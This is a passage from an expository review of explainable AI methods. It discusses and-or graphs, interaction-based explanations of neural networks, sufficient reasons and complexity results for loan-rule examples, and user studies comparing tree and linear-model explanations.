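│   ├── pinch, then twist   0.3
│   └── twist               0.2
└── pull the cap off
```

The other model was a neural network that predicted the next action from the forces and position of the robot's gripper. The robot chose the action that was most likely given both the graph and the network's prediction. Suppose the robot has grasped the cap, and the network gives pushing a probability of 0.2, pinching 0.7 and twisting 0.1. Multiplying these by the graph's probabilities gives 0.10, 0.21 and 0.02, so the robot pinches, although pushing is the most likely action under the graph alone.

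Edmonds and colleagues had the robot try to open five bottles, two of which were not in the demonstrations, 31 times each. The combined system succeeded significantly more often than either model alone. The graph and the network did not differ significantly overall (P = 0.72), but the network did better on the bottle with the pinching lock and the graph did better on the new bottles.

They then recruited 163 psychology students and excluded 13 who had not understood the display of forces. That left 150 people in five groups of 30. Everyone watched the same two videos, one of the robot opening a bottle and one of it failing to. One group saw only the videos. Another also saw a symbolic display of the robot's planned actions, which came from the graph and changed as the robot moved. A third saw a display of the forces on the gripper, and a fourth saw both displays. The last group read a short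 text after each video about why the robot had succeeded or failed.

Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted or believed that the robot could open a medicine bottle. They then watched a new video without any explanation and repeatedly predicted the robot's next action from eight options. The table compares each group with participants who saw only the videos. P is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the explanation had no effect.

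| Explanation | Trust in the robot | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic display | higher (P = 0.027) | higher (P = 0.004) |
| Display of forces | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Both displays | higher (P = 0.019) | higher (P = 0.002) |
| Text summary | no significant difference | higher (P = 0.036) |

The groups that saw the real-time symbolic display, alone or with the forces, also trusted the robot more than the group that saw the text, but their predictions of what it would do were not significantly better.

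Even the result on trust is fairly weak. Five groups allow ten pairwise comparisons, and some are likely to look significant by chance. A strict correction would require P below 0.005. Only the improved predictions of the two groups with the symbolic display meet that standard, and none of the differences in trust do.

The text also differed from the displays in more than format. The researchers wrote it themselves, it had less detail, and participants saw it only after the robot had finished. Showing participants a sentence about each action as it happened might have worked as well as the display.

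Edmonds and colleagues conclude that the parts of a system that best foster trust are not necessarily those that contribute most to its performance. The network was essential to the robot's success on the hardest bottle, yet showing people the forces it used had no measurable effect on their trust. The two models were about equally successful overall, however, so this does not mean that people trusted the less useful one. They responded to only one of the two, possibly because coloured patches on a gripper are harder to interpret than the names of actions.

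### What a trust rating leaves open

A higher trust rating is an improvement only if people previously trusted the robot too little. All five groups judged the same robot, so its ability can't explain why their ratings differed. If it opens a certain bottle half the time, a rise from 40 to 50 might bring people closer to the truth, while a rise from 60 to 70 would take them further from it. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to compare the ratings with the robot's success rate on that bottle, or show people a good robot and a bad one and test whether the explanation helps them trust the good one.

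Edmonds and colleagues treat correct predictions as a second measure of trust, reasoning that people trust a machine more when they can predict it. Predictions are better evidence of understanding than ratings, because they can be wrong. But people can predict a system without trusting it. Someone who knows the loan rule can be certain that the program will refuse C and still think the rule is bad. The new video also showed a successful attempt, so the test did not measure whether people could predict a failure.

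### The task or the robot

A graph learned from human demonstrations describes how people do a task. It also describes how a robot does the task only if the robot uses the graph. Edmonds and colleagues' robot did, so the graph was a faithful account of part of its decision process. The account was incomplete because the network could override the graph, as in the example where the robot pinches the cap. If the robot then failed because it pinched too lightly, the symbolic display could show the right actions in the right order without showing the cause.

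Suppose that a neural network alone controls the robot, and someone displays the same graph beside it. The robot would still grasp, loosen and pull, because those are the steps for opening a bottle. The graph would match most of what viewers saw and might help them predict the next action, but it would be a post-hoc rationalisation. As with a path through a knowledge graph, an engineer could test whether the graph controls the robot by deleting a branch, such as "push, then twist", and seeing whether the robot stops pushing.

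### Dialogues built on and-or graphs

The same university's contribution to DARPA's programme included a system that answers questions about its own perception. *X-ToM* (Akula, Liu and colleagues, 2019) uses an and-or graph of the human body to recognise body parts, poses and actions in photographs. And-nodes divide the body into parts, and or-nodes give alternative ways of dividing it. The system can detect a part directly from the image (an arm), infer it from smaller parts it has already found (an upper body from the arms and torso), or infer it from a larger part (a leg from the outline of the lower body). An example in Gunning's programme update explains face recognition in the same way, with scores for the face itself, for the eyes, nose and mouth, and for the surrounding head and shoulders.

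The system explains itself through a game. The user sees a blurred photograph and has to work out, for example, whether the person in it is walking or running. The user asks questions such as "Where is the left arm?", and the system answers by sharpening a small circle of the image, called a bubble. It estimates what the user already knows and uses that estimate to choose the next bubble. In 500 test games, users solved the task 81.3% of the time with an average of 10.5 bubbles. A version without this estimate did about as well (77.1%) but needed 28 bubbles. When three graduate students chose the bubbles, users succeeded in 78.9% of games with only six, so the system still showed more than necessary.

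Akula and colleagues then tested whether people understood the system. They divided 120 people with no background in computer vision into three groups. One group saw only the system's answers, another also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the output, and the third used the dialogue. Everyone then looked at new photographs and predicted what the system would detect and what it would miss.

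The scoring measures trust better than a rating does because it shows when someone trusts the system blindly. Justified positive trust is the share of the system's successes that a person expected, and justified negative trust is the share of its failures that they expected. If the system finds eight body parts and misses two, someone who expects it to find all ten scores 100% for positive trust and 0% for negative trust.

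The dialogue group scored significantly higher on both measures, while people with saliency maps did no better than people with no explanation. The dialogue group also rated their explanations as more useful, sufficient and detailed, but the groups did not differ significantly in how understandable they found their explanations.

This is good evidence for the dialogue as a whole but provides little evidence about and-or graphs as a form of explanation, because users saw bubbles rather than the graph. They could also ask questions, and the test covered the three ways of finding a part, which the dialogue showed and the saliency maps did not. Another kind of model might have supported an equally good dialogue.

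Akula, Wang and colleagues (2021) later applied the dialogue to an ordinary image-recognition neural network in *CX-ToM*. They describe and-or graphs as explainable without extra tools, but write that such simple models usually perform worse than neural networks. The new explanations are counterfactual and refer to visible features. For instance, to change the network's answer from "goat" to "sheep", the animal in the image would need to gain wool and lose its beard and horns.

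### And-or interactions in a neural network

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University looks for and-or structure in neural networks that were not designed with and-nodes or or-nodes. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (Li and Zhang, 2023) gives two examples from networks that judge the sentiment of a sentence. In "sit down and take it easy", the words "take", "it" and "easy" have a joint effect that disappears if any of them is missing, so they form an and-interaction. In a review that calls a film boring and disappointing, either adjective is enough to make the review negative, so they form an or-interaction.

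To measure these effects, researchers hide some of the inputs by replacing them with neutral baseline values, and run the network on the rest. If v(L) is the output when only the inputs in the set L are visible, the and-interaction of a set S is:

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) × v(L)

The sum covers every subset L of S, including the empty set and S itself. For two inputs, the sum is the output with both, minus the output with each alone, plus the output with neither. This is the extra effect of having both inputs together. Or-interactions have a similar formula, which starts with all the inputs and removes some.

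The loan program's approval of A shows what the results look like. If hiding a feature means replacing A's value with C's, these are the interactions with a nonzero effect:

| And-interactions | Effect | Or-interactions | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| low debt and income | +1 | low debt | +1 |
| low debt and guarantor | +1 | income or guarantor | +1 |
| all three | −1 | at least one of the three | −1 |

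In each column, adding up the effects whose conditions hold gives the right decision for all eight kinds of applicant. A's total in the left column is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which means approval. The −1 is there because A would otherwise score 2 for having two kinds of backing, but a reader could easily mistake the −1 for a penalty for having all three.

Li and Zhang divide the output between the two kinds of interaction, using the mixture with the smallest total absolute strength. For the loan rule, both columns total 3 and no mixture has a smaller total, so they tie under this criterion. Neither column shows the rule's structure, an "or" inside an "and", because each interaction is a flat set of inputs. But the interactions keep more information than a bar chart. Dividing each and-interaction equally among its inputs gives A's Shapley values relative to C.

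*Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2023) draws and-interactions as an and-or graph. Inputs are at the bottom, with and-nodes above them, and combinations that occur often get their own nodes. The root adds up the effects, so the graph can include weights, but the root is no longer an "or" in the usual sense. Each sentence or image gets its own graph, so the explanation is local.

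### Whether a few interactions are enough

Ren and colleagues prove that a graph with all the interactions reproduces the network's output for every way of hiding the inputs. This would be true of any system, even one that produced random numbers, because *n* inputs can be hidden in 2ⁿ ways and have 2ⁿ possible and-interactions, which gives one adjustable number for each output. They also make the surprising claim that most interactions are close to zero, and found that between 10 and 100 were usually enough to approximate the output.

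Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, extended this to language models with up to 14 billion parameters. They chose ten words or phrases in each prompt and measured their effect on the model's score for the next word. On average, about 10 to 79 of the 2,048 possible and- and or-interactions had a noticeable effect, depending on the model, a range that also covers image and 3D-shape models. The 100 strongest interactions accounted for about 99.7% of the variation in the output. *Learning to Understand* (2024), from outside the group, also found that a few such terms were enough in three test cases.

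According to Zhang and colleagues' theory, a model will have few strong interactions if its average output rises steadily and smoothly as more inputs become visible, and if positive and negative effects don't cancel each other too much. They measured the amount of cancellation rather than deriving it. The group's earlier proof, in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, also assumed that the most complex interactions were absent.

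An output that is not smooth can need many interactions. Under the rule "at least 5 of 10 conditions", the decision jumps from refusal to approval at the fifth condition. With and-interactions alone, this rule needs 638 nonzero terms, the largest in magnitude being −126, although the output is always 0 or 1. With or-interactions alone, it needs 386. If the bank's system gave a score that rose by one point for each condition, ten terms would be enough. The number of interactions therefore depends on which output the researchers explain as well as on how complicated the system is.

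According to *SPEX* (2025), and-interactions can also amplify small variations in the output, which limits their practical use. An interaction between ten inputs adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, so if each were wrong by 0.01, the errors could add up to more than 10. Random errors of that size would mostly cancel, but would still typically leave a total error of about 0.3. Zhang's group acknowledges the problem in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) and removes small variations before calculating the interactions. Ren and colleagues also adjust the baseline values to get fewer strong interactions. Both steps make the graph easier to read, but some of its simplicity then comes from the method rather than the model.

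The calculation also requires many runs of the network, from 1,024 for ten inputs to over a billion for 30. Ren and colleagues concede that their method is far from efficient. SPEX uses a different mathematical representation that is less sensitive to small errors, and according to *ProxySPEX* (2025) it can handle about 1,000 inputs.

In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) object to using a single positive or negative number to describe how two inputs work together. Such a number can't distinguish inputs that are useful on their own from inputs that can replace each other or that work only in combination. Their proof concerns scores for pairs, so it doesn't apply to a full set of interactions, which can include a term for three inputs. But the full set can be confusing in a similar way. A's income and guarantor can replace each other,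 yet their and-interaction is zero, and the overlap appears only in the −1 for all three features together.

### Interactions in language models

In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared the interactions that different language models use to predict the same word from the same prompt. They report 50 to 150 interactions per prompt. In one case, the words "strong" and "spatial" together raised a model's score for "variation" by 0.87. The models had many interactions in common, especially those between only a few words, and more advanced models shared more of them. Interactions found in only one model tended to involve more words, and their positive and negative effects largely cancelled out.

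Lou and colleagues suggest that these cancelling interactions behave like noise. If so, a reader could skip them and concentrate on the shared ones. But an interaction can cancel another and still be essential. In the loan rule, the −1 cancels one of the +1s, and the total for A would be wrong without it. A better test would be to delete the cancelling interactions and measure how much less accurately the rest predict the model's output on different versions of the prompt.

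Later papers apply the group's method to other questions about language models. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses it to study how a model's output changes with its prompt, and *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) uses it to study fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples.

Zhang and colleagues accept that the interactions are not fully equivalent to the function that the network computes. The interactions describe how the network's output changes when someone hides parts of one input, but they don't identify the steps inside the network. They also depend on which parts the researchers choose to hide. For example, if a bank's language model refuses applicants from a certain postcode, an analyst might choose ten phrases from an application to hide but leave out the address. The postcode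 would then stay visible in all 1,024 combinations of hidden and visible phrases, so the graph could match every output without showing that the postcode affected the decision.

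## Turning one form into another, and what is lost

A decision tree becomes an and-or graph if we join its approving paths with "or". The income-first tree for the loan rule has two such paths. An applicant must meet every condition on a path, so each path is an and-node:

```
approve (OR)
├── low debt AND steady income
└── low debt AND no steady income AND guarantor
```

A program can do this in time proportional to the size of the tree, as Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) note in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*. The debt-first tree gives the same graph, except for the order of the conditions.

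This graph gives the right decision for every applicant, but it isn't ideal for applicant A, who has low debt, an income and a guarantor. Every applicant follows exactly one path through a tree, so the two branches can never both hold. A satisfies only the first branch, because the second, which includes the guarantor, is for people without an income.

*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) describes a repair in which a program adds a branch at each question in the tree for people who would be approved whichever way they answered. For the income question, that branch is "low debt AND guarantor". The program then deletes every branch that contradicts A's details, including the one with "no steady income". This leaves "low debt AND steady income" or "low debt AND guarantor", A's two sufficient reasons. The paper calls this result the complete reason. The program can build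 it in time proportional to the size of the tree, even when the complete reason contains a huge number of sufficient reasons.

Converting an and-or graph to a decision tree loses no information about the decisions, but the tree can be much larger. Suppose a bank asks for ten pairs of documents and approves anyone who has both documents from at least one pair. The and-or graph has 20 leaves. The bank refuses anyone who lacks exactly one document from each pair, and there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such combinations of missing documents. Each path to a refusal must include a missing document from every pair, so no two of these combinations can share a leaf. Any correct tree therefore needs at least 1,024 refusal leaves.

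### Following applicant A through the forms

A proof is one solution subgraph of an and-or graph, and the facts at the bottom of the proof form a feature list. We can measure what A loses at each conversion by counting the rules that still fit what A has seen. Three yes-or-no features have eight combinations, so they allow 2⁸ = 256 rules.

| What A sees | What A can no longer recover | Rules that fit |
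|---|---|---|
| The complete and-or graph | the order of the tree's questions | 1 |
| Both proofs | how the bank treats people with high debt who lack an income or a guarantor | 8 |
| The proof through the income | the alternative of having a guarantor | 36 |
| "Low debt, steady income", as a sufficient reason | the steps from the facts to the decision | 36 |
| The same two names with no stated meaning | whether the two features are enough | 128 |

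The counts of 8 and 36 both assume A knows that every fact in a proof is necessary. The count of 8 also assumes A knows there are no other proofs. The count stays at 36 when the proof becomes a list because the intermediate conclusion, "backing", doesn't let A predict anything more.

With more complicated rules, a list of facts can correspond to many proofs. In *The Complexity of Why-Provenance for Datalog Queries*, Calautti, Livshits and colleagues (2023) study a database language in which a rule's conclusion can feed back into its own conditions. In their example, one conclusion has infinitely many proofs, because a proof can repeat a loop any number of times. But these proofs use only two different sets of facts, so nobody could tell from the facts which proof a program had found.

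The bar chart has to be calculated from a complete description, such as the tree or the graph, so it doesn't belong at the end of this chain. Its Shapley values depend on the decisions for other applicants, which A's proof and list don't contain.

The earlier example of two banks with identical charts showed that the bars don't reveal how the features interact. Among the 256 yes-or-no rules, only the loan rule produces A's chart, but to discover this A would have to know the comparison group and test all the other rules. Even then, other charts fit more than one rule. If a bank approves people who meet at least two of the three conditions, each of A's bars is 1/6. The bars would be the same at a second bank that approves people who meet exactly one condition or all three. If A loses the guarantor, the first of these banks still approves the loan and the second refuses it.

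### Losses that change what a person should do

An applicant who can see the whole rule doesn't need to know the order of the questions. Most applicants don't need the word "backing" either, though it could matter to someone reviewing the bank's policy.

Losing an alternative is more serious. If A sees only the proof that relies on income, A might keep an unwanted job just to qualify for another loan.

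Losing a reason can also mislead C, who has high debt, no income and no guarantor. C needs both sufficient reasons to see that no single change is enough.

The complete set of sufficient reasons always determines the contrastive explanations, which are the minimal changes that can alter the decision. According to *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023), the reverse also holds, because a sufficient reason is a minimal set containing at least one feature from every minimal change. For A, the minimal changes that would lead to a refusal are {debt} and {income, guarantor}. Picking one feature from each gives the sufficient reasons, {debt, income} and {debt, guarantor}. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) derived this link from earlier work on contradictory sets of statements. A program can therefore convert one complete set into the other without losing information,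 but it can't do this from a single reason.

Darwiche and Hirth show that changing a single feature is certain to alter a decision if that feature appears in every sufficient reason for it. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) gives the example of a college applicant whose rejection has two sufficient reasons. One is a low test score, a medium grade average and a failed interview, and the other is a failed essay and a failed interview. Passing the interview would have been enough to change the decision, because the failed interview is in both reasons. An applicant who saw only the second reason might have spent months on the essay, which would not have helped on its own.

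### How hard the reasons are to find

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if a program can solve it in polynomial time, which means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. For harder problems, they use these classes:

- An NP-complete problem has solutions that are quick to check, but most researchers believe that no polynomial-time method can always find them.
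- A coNP-complete problem is similar, except that the quick check is for a counterexample.
- A #P-complete problem involves counting all the solutions, which can be hard even when finding one is easy.
- A Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem would probably stay hard even for a computer that could solve any NP problem in one step.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues compared three kinds of model in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020). The linear model here approves anyone whose total reaches a threshold.

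| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this set of features guarantee the decision? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| What is the smallest change that alters the decision? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| If some features are unknown, how many ways of filling them in lead to approval? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

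Every question is at least as hard to answer for neural networks as for trees or linear models, while trees and linear models are each easier than the other on one question. This fits the common view that trees and linear models are easier to interpret. But the complexity classes describe how hard a question is for a computer in the worst case, and Barceló and colleagues do not claim that these classes measure how well a person understands a model.

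A program can easily find one sufficient reason for a tree's decision by dropping unnecessary conditions one at a time. This may not be the shortest reason, because the result depends on which condition the program tries first. Audemard and colleagues illustrate this with a tree that recognises Cattleya orchids. One plant has fragrant flowers, large flowers, one or two leaves, and a sympodial growth pattern. If the program drops the fragrance first, it has to keep the other three features, although the fragrance and the growth pattern would have been enough.

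This difficulty seems minor in practice. Audemard and colleagues report detailed results for trees trained on 12 datasets. On 11 of them, the reasons found by the simple method had the same median length as the shortest reasons.

The number of reasons is a bigger problem. In the trees that Audemard and colleagues built for a lending dataset, the median decision had about 459 trillion sufficient reasons. A program that listed a million per second would need more than 14 years to list them all. These trees were large, with about 2,600 nodes and 1,100 yes-or-no features on average, because the researchers set no limit on depth and the learning program split numerical features into many thresholds. A bank that used a small tree would have far fewer reasons to deal with. But the researchers also prove that the number of reasons can grow exponentially with the number of features in a tree that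 is not especially deep.

Minimal changes are much easier to list. For C, a program can take each approving path in the debt-first tree and list the conditions C fails. C must change the debt and the income to follow the path "low debt, steady income", or the debt and the guarantor to follow "low debt, no steady income, guarantor". The program then discards any set of conditions that contains a smaller one. Each path gives at most one set, so there can't be more minimal changes than paths. In the lending trees, the median decision had 157 minimal changes, and the median change involved three features. A refused applicant couldn't use a list of 157 changes, but a bank could pick out the easiest few.

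### Choosing which reasons to show

If there are too many reasons to show, a program could choose a few that differ as much as possible. Calautti, Milani and Pieris (2026), in *Diverse Why-Provenance for Datalog Queries*, do this for the sets of facts behind a database result. The distance between two sets is the number of facts that are in one but not the other. For example, A's two reasons have a distance of 2, because one contains the income and the other the guarantor. The program looks for the group of sets with the largest total distance.

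Finding the best group is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, even for some queries with a single rule. In experiments, exact methods were practical only for groups of up to three. A faster method guarantees at least half of the best possible total distance. In the experiments, it usually came close to the best and mostly took well under a second.

Variety would help A, whose two reasons suggest different ways to keep the loan. It may be less useful when the reasons involve facts that nobody can change. A set of reasons chosen for variety might also leave out the one that rules out an applicant's plan.

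Another approach is to look for features that appear in many sufficient reasons. Audemard and colleagues can quickly find the features that appear in all of them and those that appear in at least one. The median lending decision had 8 of the first kind and 226 of the second. Changing any one of the 8 would alter the decision, so that list is more useful to an applicant than an arbitrary sufficient reason, which had a median length of 16 features.

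### Reasons that usually hold

Sufficient reasons can be long because they allow no exceptions. A probabilistic sufficient reason, like an anchor, only has to give the same decision with at least a chosen probability, δ, when the other features vary at random. If all eight kinds of loan applicant are equally common, the bank approves 75% of applicants with low debt. "Low debt" is therefore a probabilistic sufficient reason for every approval when δ is 0.75, but not when δ is 0.9.

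Allowing exceptions makes reasons shorter but harder to find. Adding a fact to an ordinary sufficient reason never weakens its guarantee, but adding one to a probabilistic reason can make the outcome less likely. For example, B has low debt and a guarantor but no steady income. "Low debt" alone gives a 75% chance of approval, while "low debt, no steady income" gives only 50%.

So dropping features one at a time can fail. Suppose a bank approves people who meet all three conditions or at most one of them, and δ is 5/8. For someone who meets all three, fixing all the features makes approval certain, but fixing any two gives a probability of only 1/2. A program that drops one feature at a time would therefore stop with all three still on the list. But the bank approves five of the eight kinds of applicant, so the empty list reaches 5/8.

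*On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) proves that, even for decision trees, no polynomial-time method can always find a probabilistic reason from which nothing more can be removed, unless every NP problem can be solved in polynomial time. An exception is a tree in which meeting another condition never hurts an applicant, as in the loan rule. Programs for solving logic problems also found such reasons in practical examples, so the result doesn't rule out using them.

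The problem is easier for the system as a whole. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) defines a global version by averaging over all cases. For the loan rule, two random applicants with the same debt status get the same decision 81% of the time on average. This rises to 87.5% if they also match on income, and to 100% if they match on all three features. Adding a feature never lowers this average, so removing features one at a time works.

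When the probabilities come from a fixed dataset, this takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, including a neural network. Finding the corresponding reason for a single decision remains intractable for neural networks. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can even guarantee finding a reason whose length is within a fixed multiple of the shortest.

C wants to know about a single decision, so the global result is little help. A global reason can also leave out a rule that affects few people. In the earlier example, a bank's network wrongly refused 30 of 1,000 applicants because of their postcode. Applicants in that sample who matched on debt, income and guarantor would still get the same decision at least 94% of the time. With δ at 0.9, those three features would count as a global reason without the postcode.

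### Computing the bars

Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) report in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that, for independent features, calculating Shapley values is about as hard as calculating the system's average output. Calculating them is tractable for decision trees and linear regression but #P-hard for logistic regression, a common method in credit scoring that turns a weighted sum into a probability. A simple-looking model can therefore have a bar chart of Shapley values that is hard to compute exactly.

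The way a rule is written also matters, because a program can add the probabilities of an or-node's branches if they can't both hold. In the tree's version of the loan rule, half of the people with low debt have an income, and another quarter have a guarantor but no income. The loan program therefore approves 1/2 × (1/2 + 1/4) = 3/8 of all applicants. In the shorter graph, "low debt AND (income OR guarantor)", adding the probabilities would give 1/2 × (1/2 + 1/2) = 1/2, which is too high because people like A, who have both an income and a guarantor, are counted twice.

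Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* that exact Shapley values can be computed efficiently for logical circuits if no two branches of an or-node can be true at once and no two branches of an and-node share a feature. If either condition is dropped, the problem is #P-hard. For rules written as a list of alternatives, they also prove that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can reliably approximate the values or even tell which of two features has the larger one.

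The version of the graph with exclusive branches makes A's bars easy for the computer to calculate, while the version with overlapping branches makes A's two ways to qualify obvious to the applicant. A bank with a small rule can use both, but converting a large graph into one with exclusive branches may make it much larger.

How hard the bars are to compute also depends on how they are defined. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) compared several versions in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*. When the probabilities come from a dataset, the original version, based on what an observer would expect, is NP-hard even for decision trees. The version that popular software typically calculates is tractable for trees. It ignores links between features, and it gave home ownership no bar in the earlier example. Every version they studied is intractable for neural networks.

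### What this means for large neural networks

In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) studied what makes exact Shapley values hard to compute for binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations can take only two values. The computation remains hard when the number of layers is fixed, but becomes tractable when the number of units in each layer is fixed. This result is encouraging for narrow networks but offers little help with large language models, which have thousands of units per layer and far more than two possible values for each weight.

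Another option is to compile a network into a logical circuit, as researchers have done for some binary networks. A program could then quickly calculate the Shapley values shown as bars. But these values are hard to compute for such networks in general, so compiling must sometimes be slow or produce a large circuit.

For large networks, people therefore approximate by grouping the input into a few phrases, sampling some of the combinations, or fitting a surrogate tree. KernelSHAP, a sampling method, can handle larger models, but Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues point out that it gives no formal guarantee about the resulting bars. The hardness results show that no efficient method can be exact for every network, but they don't show that any particular estimate is bad, so someone who needs to rely on an estimate has to test it.

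Converting a surrogate exactly doesn't solve this problem, because a reason proven sufficient for the surrogate may have exceptions in the network.

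## Experiments that compare the forms on people

Suppose researchers show one group of people the debt-first tree and another group applicant A's bar chart, then ask both groups to predict the loan program's decisions. The group with the tree will probably do better, but this would be poor evidence that trees are better than charts, because the tree covers all eight kinds of applicant and the chart covers only A.

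A fair comparison keeps the system, the fidelity and the task the same for each form. Some systems are hard to predict whatever the explanation. If a surrogate tree matches a system in 97% of cases and a linear surrogate matches it in 80%, a person who follows both perfectly will make more mistakes in predicting the system with the linear one. The task matters because a form that makes a decision easy to predict may not show how to change it.

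The amount of information is harder to hold constant, because it can differ even between explanations with the same name. Goedhart, Birbil and Faisal (2026), for example, compared counterfactual explanations that give a single point with others that give an interval. An applicant would learn more if a bank said it would have approved the loan with any debt below 5,000 than if it said only that it would have approved the loan with a debt of 4,000.

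The bank could also write the loan rule as a score, with 2 points for low debt, 1 for a steady income and 1 for a guarantor, and approve anyone with at least 3 points. The score gives the same decisions as the debt-first tree in all eight cases, so if people consistently predicted the program better with one version than with the other, the form would be the likely reason.

### Tree rules against weights

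Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights*, came close to meeting these conditions. They trained one small neural network to classify wines as low or high quality and another to classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous, each from six features. They then fitted two surrogates to each network. The "rules" surrogate was a decision tree with two or three levels of questions. The "weights" surrogate was a linear model, which gives one answer if its total is positive and the other if it is negative.

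They picked test cases on which each surrogate agreed with the network 90% of the time and the network gave its two answers equally often. Someone who guessed would therefore be right about 50% of the time, and someone who followed either surrogate without mistakes would be right 90% of the time.

The 340 participants, all from an online recruitment site, saw either rules, weights or a random mix of the two. In 40 trials, they predicted the network's answer and then learned what it was. The explanation was visible in some of these trials and hidden in others, so that people had to remember it. In another 40 trials, they changed one feature of a wine or mushroom to try to make the network change its answer. These were the clearest differences between the two forms:

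| Task | Correct with rules | Correct with weights |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting, mushrooms, explanation visible | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Predicting, wine, explanation hidden | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Changing the network's answer, wine | 26.8% | 43.6% |

Bin Rawshan and colleagues reported only differences with P below 0.005, so the other combinations may have weaker ones. They found no significant difference between trees with two and three levels, or between linear models with three and six features.

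Their first explanation for the results is memory. When they hid the tree, correct predictions fell from 78.7% to 63.9% for mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% for wine. Hiding the weights made no significant difference. In an earlier study, 24 students thought aloud while using both forms. To use a tree from memory, the students had to recall a feature, its threshold and the next question, then repeat this one level down. One student compared a wine's value with 0.56 when the threshold was 0.72, a mistake that can lead to the wrong branch.

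Some students who had the weights did rough arithmetic, but others ignored the numbers and remembered only which answer each feature favoured. One relied mainly on knowing that a mushroom's width favoured one answer and its height the other. This shortcut takes much less memory than remembering a tree.

To test the account, Bin Rawshan and colleagues built a computer model of a participant. It stores each weight as one item in memory and each question in a tree as several. It recalls items more easily when it has used them often and recently, and it chooses strategies by weighing accuracy against time. The model's accuracy closely followed people's across the conditions of the prediction task, with a correlation of 0.91. This shows that memory limits could produce the results, but it is weaker evidence that they did, because the researchers had first adjusted the model to fit the same participants.

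Whether the relationships in the data are linear also seems to matter. In a linear model, a feature's weight shifts the prediction in the same direction whatever the feature's value, so the model can't express a rule like "poisonous if the cap is very narrow or very wide". A tree can express it with two tests of width. According to Bin Rawshan and colleagues, the relationships in the mushroom data were less linear than those in the wine data.

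Since both surrogates matched the network on 90% of the test cases, a poor fit can't directly explain why people did worse with the weights on mushrooms. But it may have made their shortcuts less accurate. In the simulations, the shortcut of remembering only the direction of each feature gave 73.3% correct predictions for wine and 52.8% for mushrooms, which is hardly better than guessing. The mushroom tree may also just have been easier to read, since it had two fewer leaves than the wine tree.

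These figures cover only people who passed a short comprehension test after the tutorial. Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded another 300 recruits, nearly half of the total, who failed it. A bank can't exclude applicants who don't understand its letters. If one form confused more recruits than the other, the exclusions would also have made that form look better than it is.

### Knowing what to change

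People found it much harder to change the network's answer than to predict it. Even with the weights, fewer than half of their attempts to change its answer about wine succeeded. For mushrooms, the form of explanation made no significant difference.

The low scores may be due more to where the surrogates' boundaries lay than to how people read the explanations. Suppose a bank's surrogate tree predicts approval for debts below 5,000, but the bank's network only approves people with debts below 4,700. An applicant who reads the tree and reduces their debt to 4,990 will be refused again. The tree could still match the network's decisions for 90% of applicants, because few of them have debts between 4,700 and 5,000.

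Bin Rawshan and colleagues found signs of this problem. People with the rules made smaller changes than people with the weights, probably because they aimed just past a threshold they remembered, but larger changes worked more often in the simulations. The researchers infer that the surrogates' boundaries differed substantially from the networks', and that crossing a threshold in the tree was especially unreliable for wine. A fidelity of 90% was therefore enough to test prediction fairly, but both groups still had poor information about what to change.

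Some of the 24 students also took the shortcut of repeating an earlier change, whether or not it suited the new case. People with the rules did this in about 43% of trials, as estimated with the computer model, and it was the least successful strategy in the simulations.

Neither group saw a counterfactual explanation, which would have stated what to change and so made the task a test of reading. Comparisons of forms generally have this problem, because almost any task favours the form that contains its answer.

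### Reading too much into an explanation

A person can understand everything in an explanation and still draw false conclusions from it. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, measured both the understanding and the false conclusions. They recruited 200 people in the UK, 79% of whom said they knew little or nothing about machine learning. The explanations covered models that predicted a person's risk of a disease from seven measurements, such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). Half of the participants saw explanations of a decision tree, and the other half of logistic regression.

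Each participant saw four explanations of their kind of model. A bar chart showed how important each feature was to the model overall. A map showed how one person's prediction would change if two features changed and the rest stayed the same. The third was a counterfactual explanation in words, and the fourth was the model itself, either drawn as a tree or written as an equation with a table of its weights. All four described the model accurately, so any misunderstanding came from the reader or the presentation, not from an inaccurate surrogate model.

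For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them as true or false, so the right answer for the other was "cannot infer". For example, the chart of overall importance might show long bars for BMI and insulin. One statement was that increasing both would raise the predicted risk, which participants couldn't infer because the chart doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the risk.

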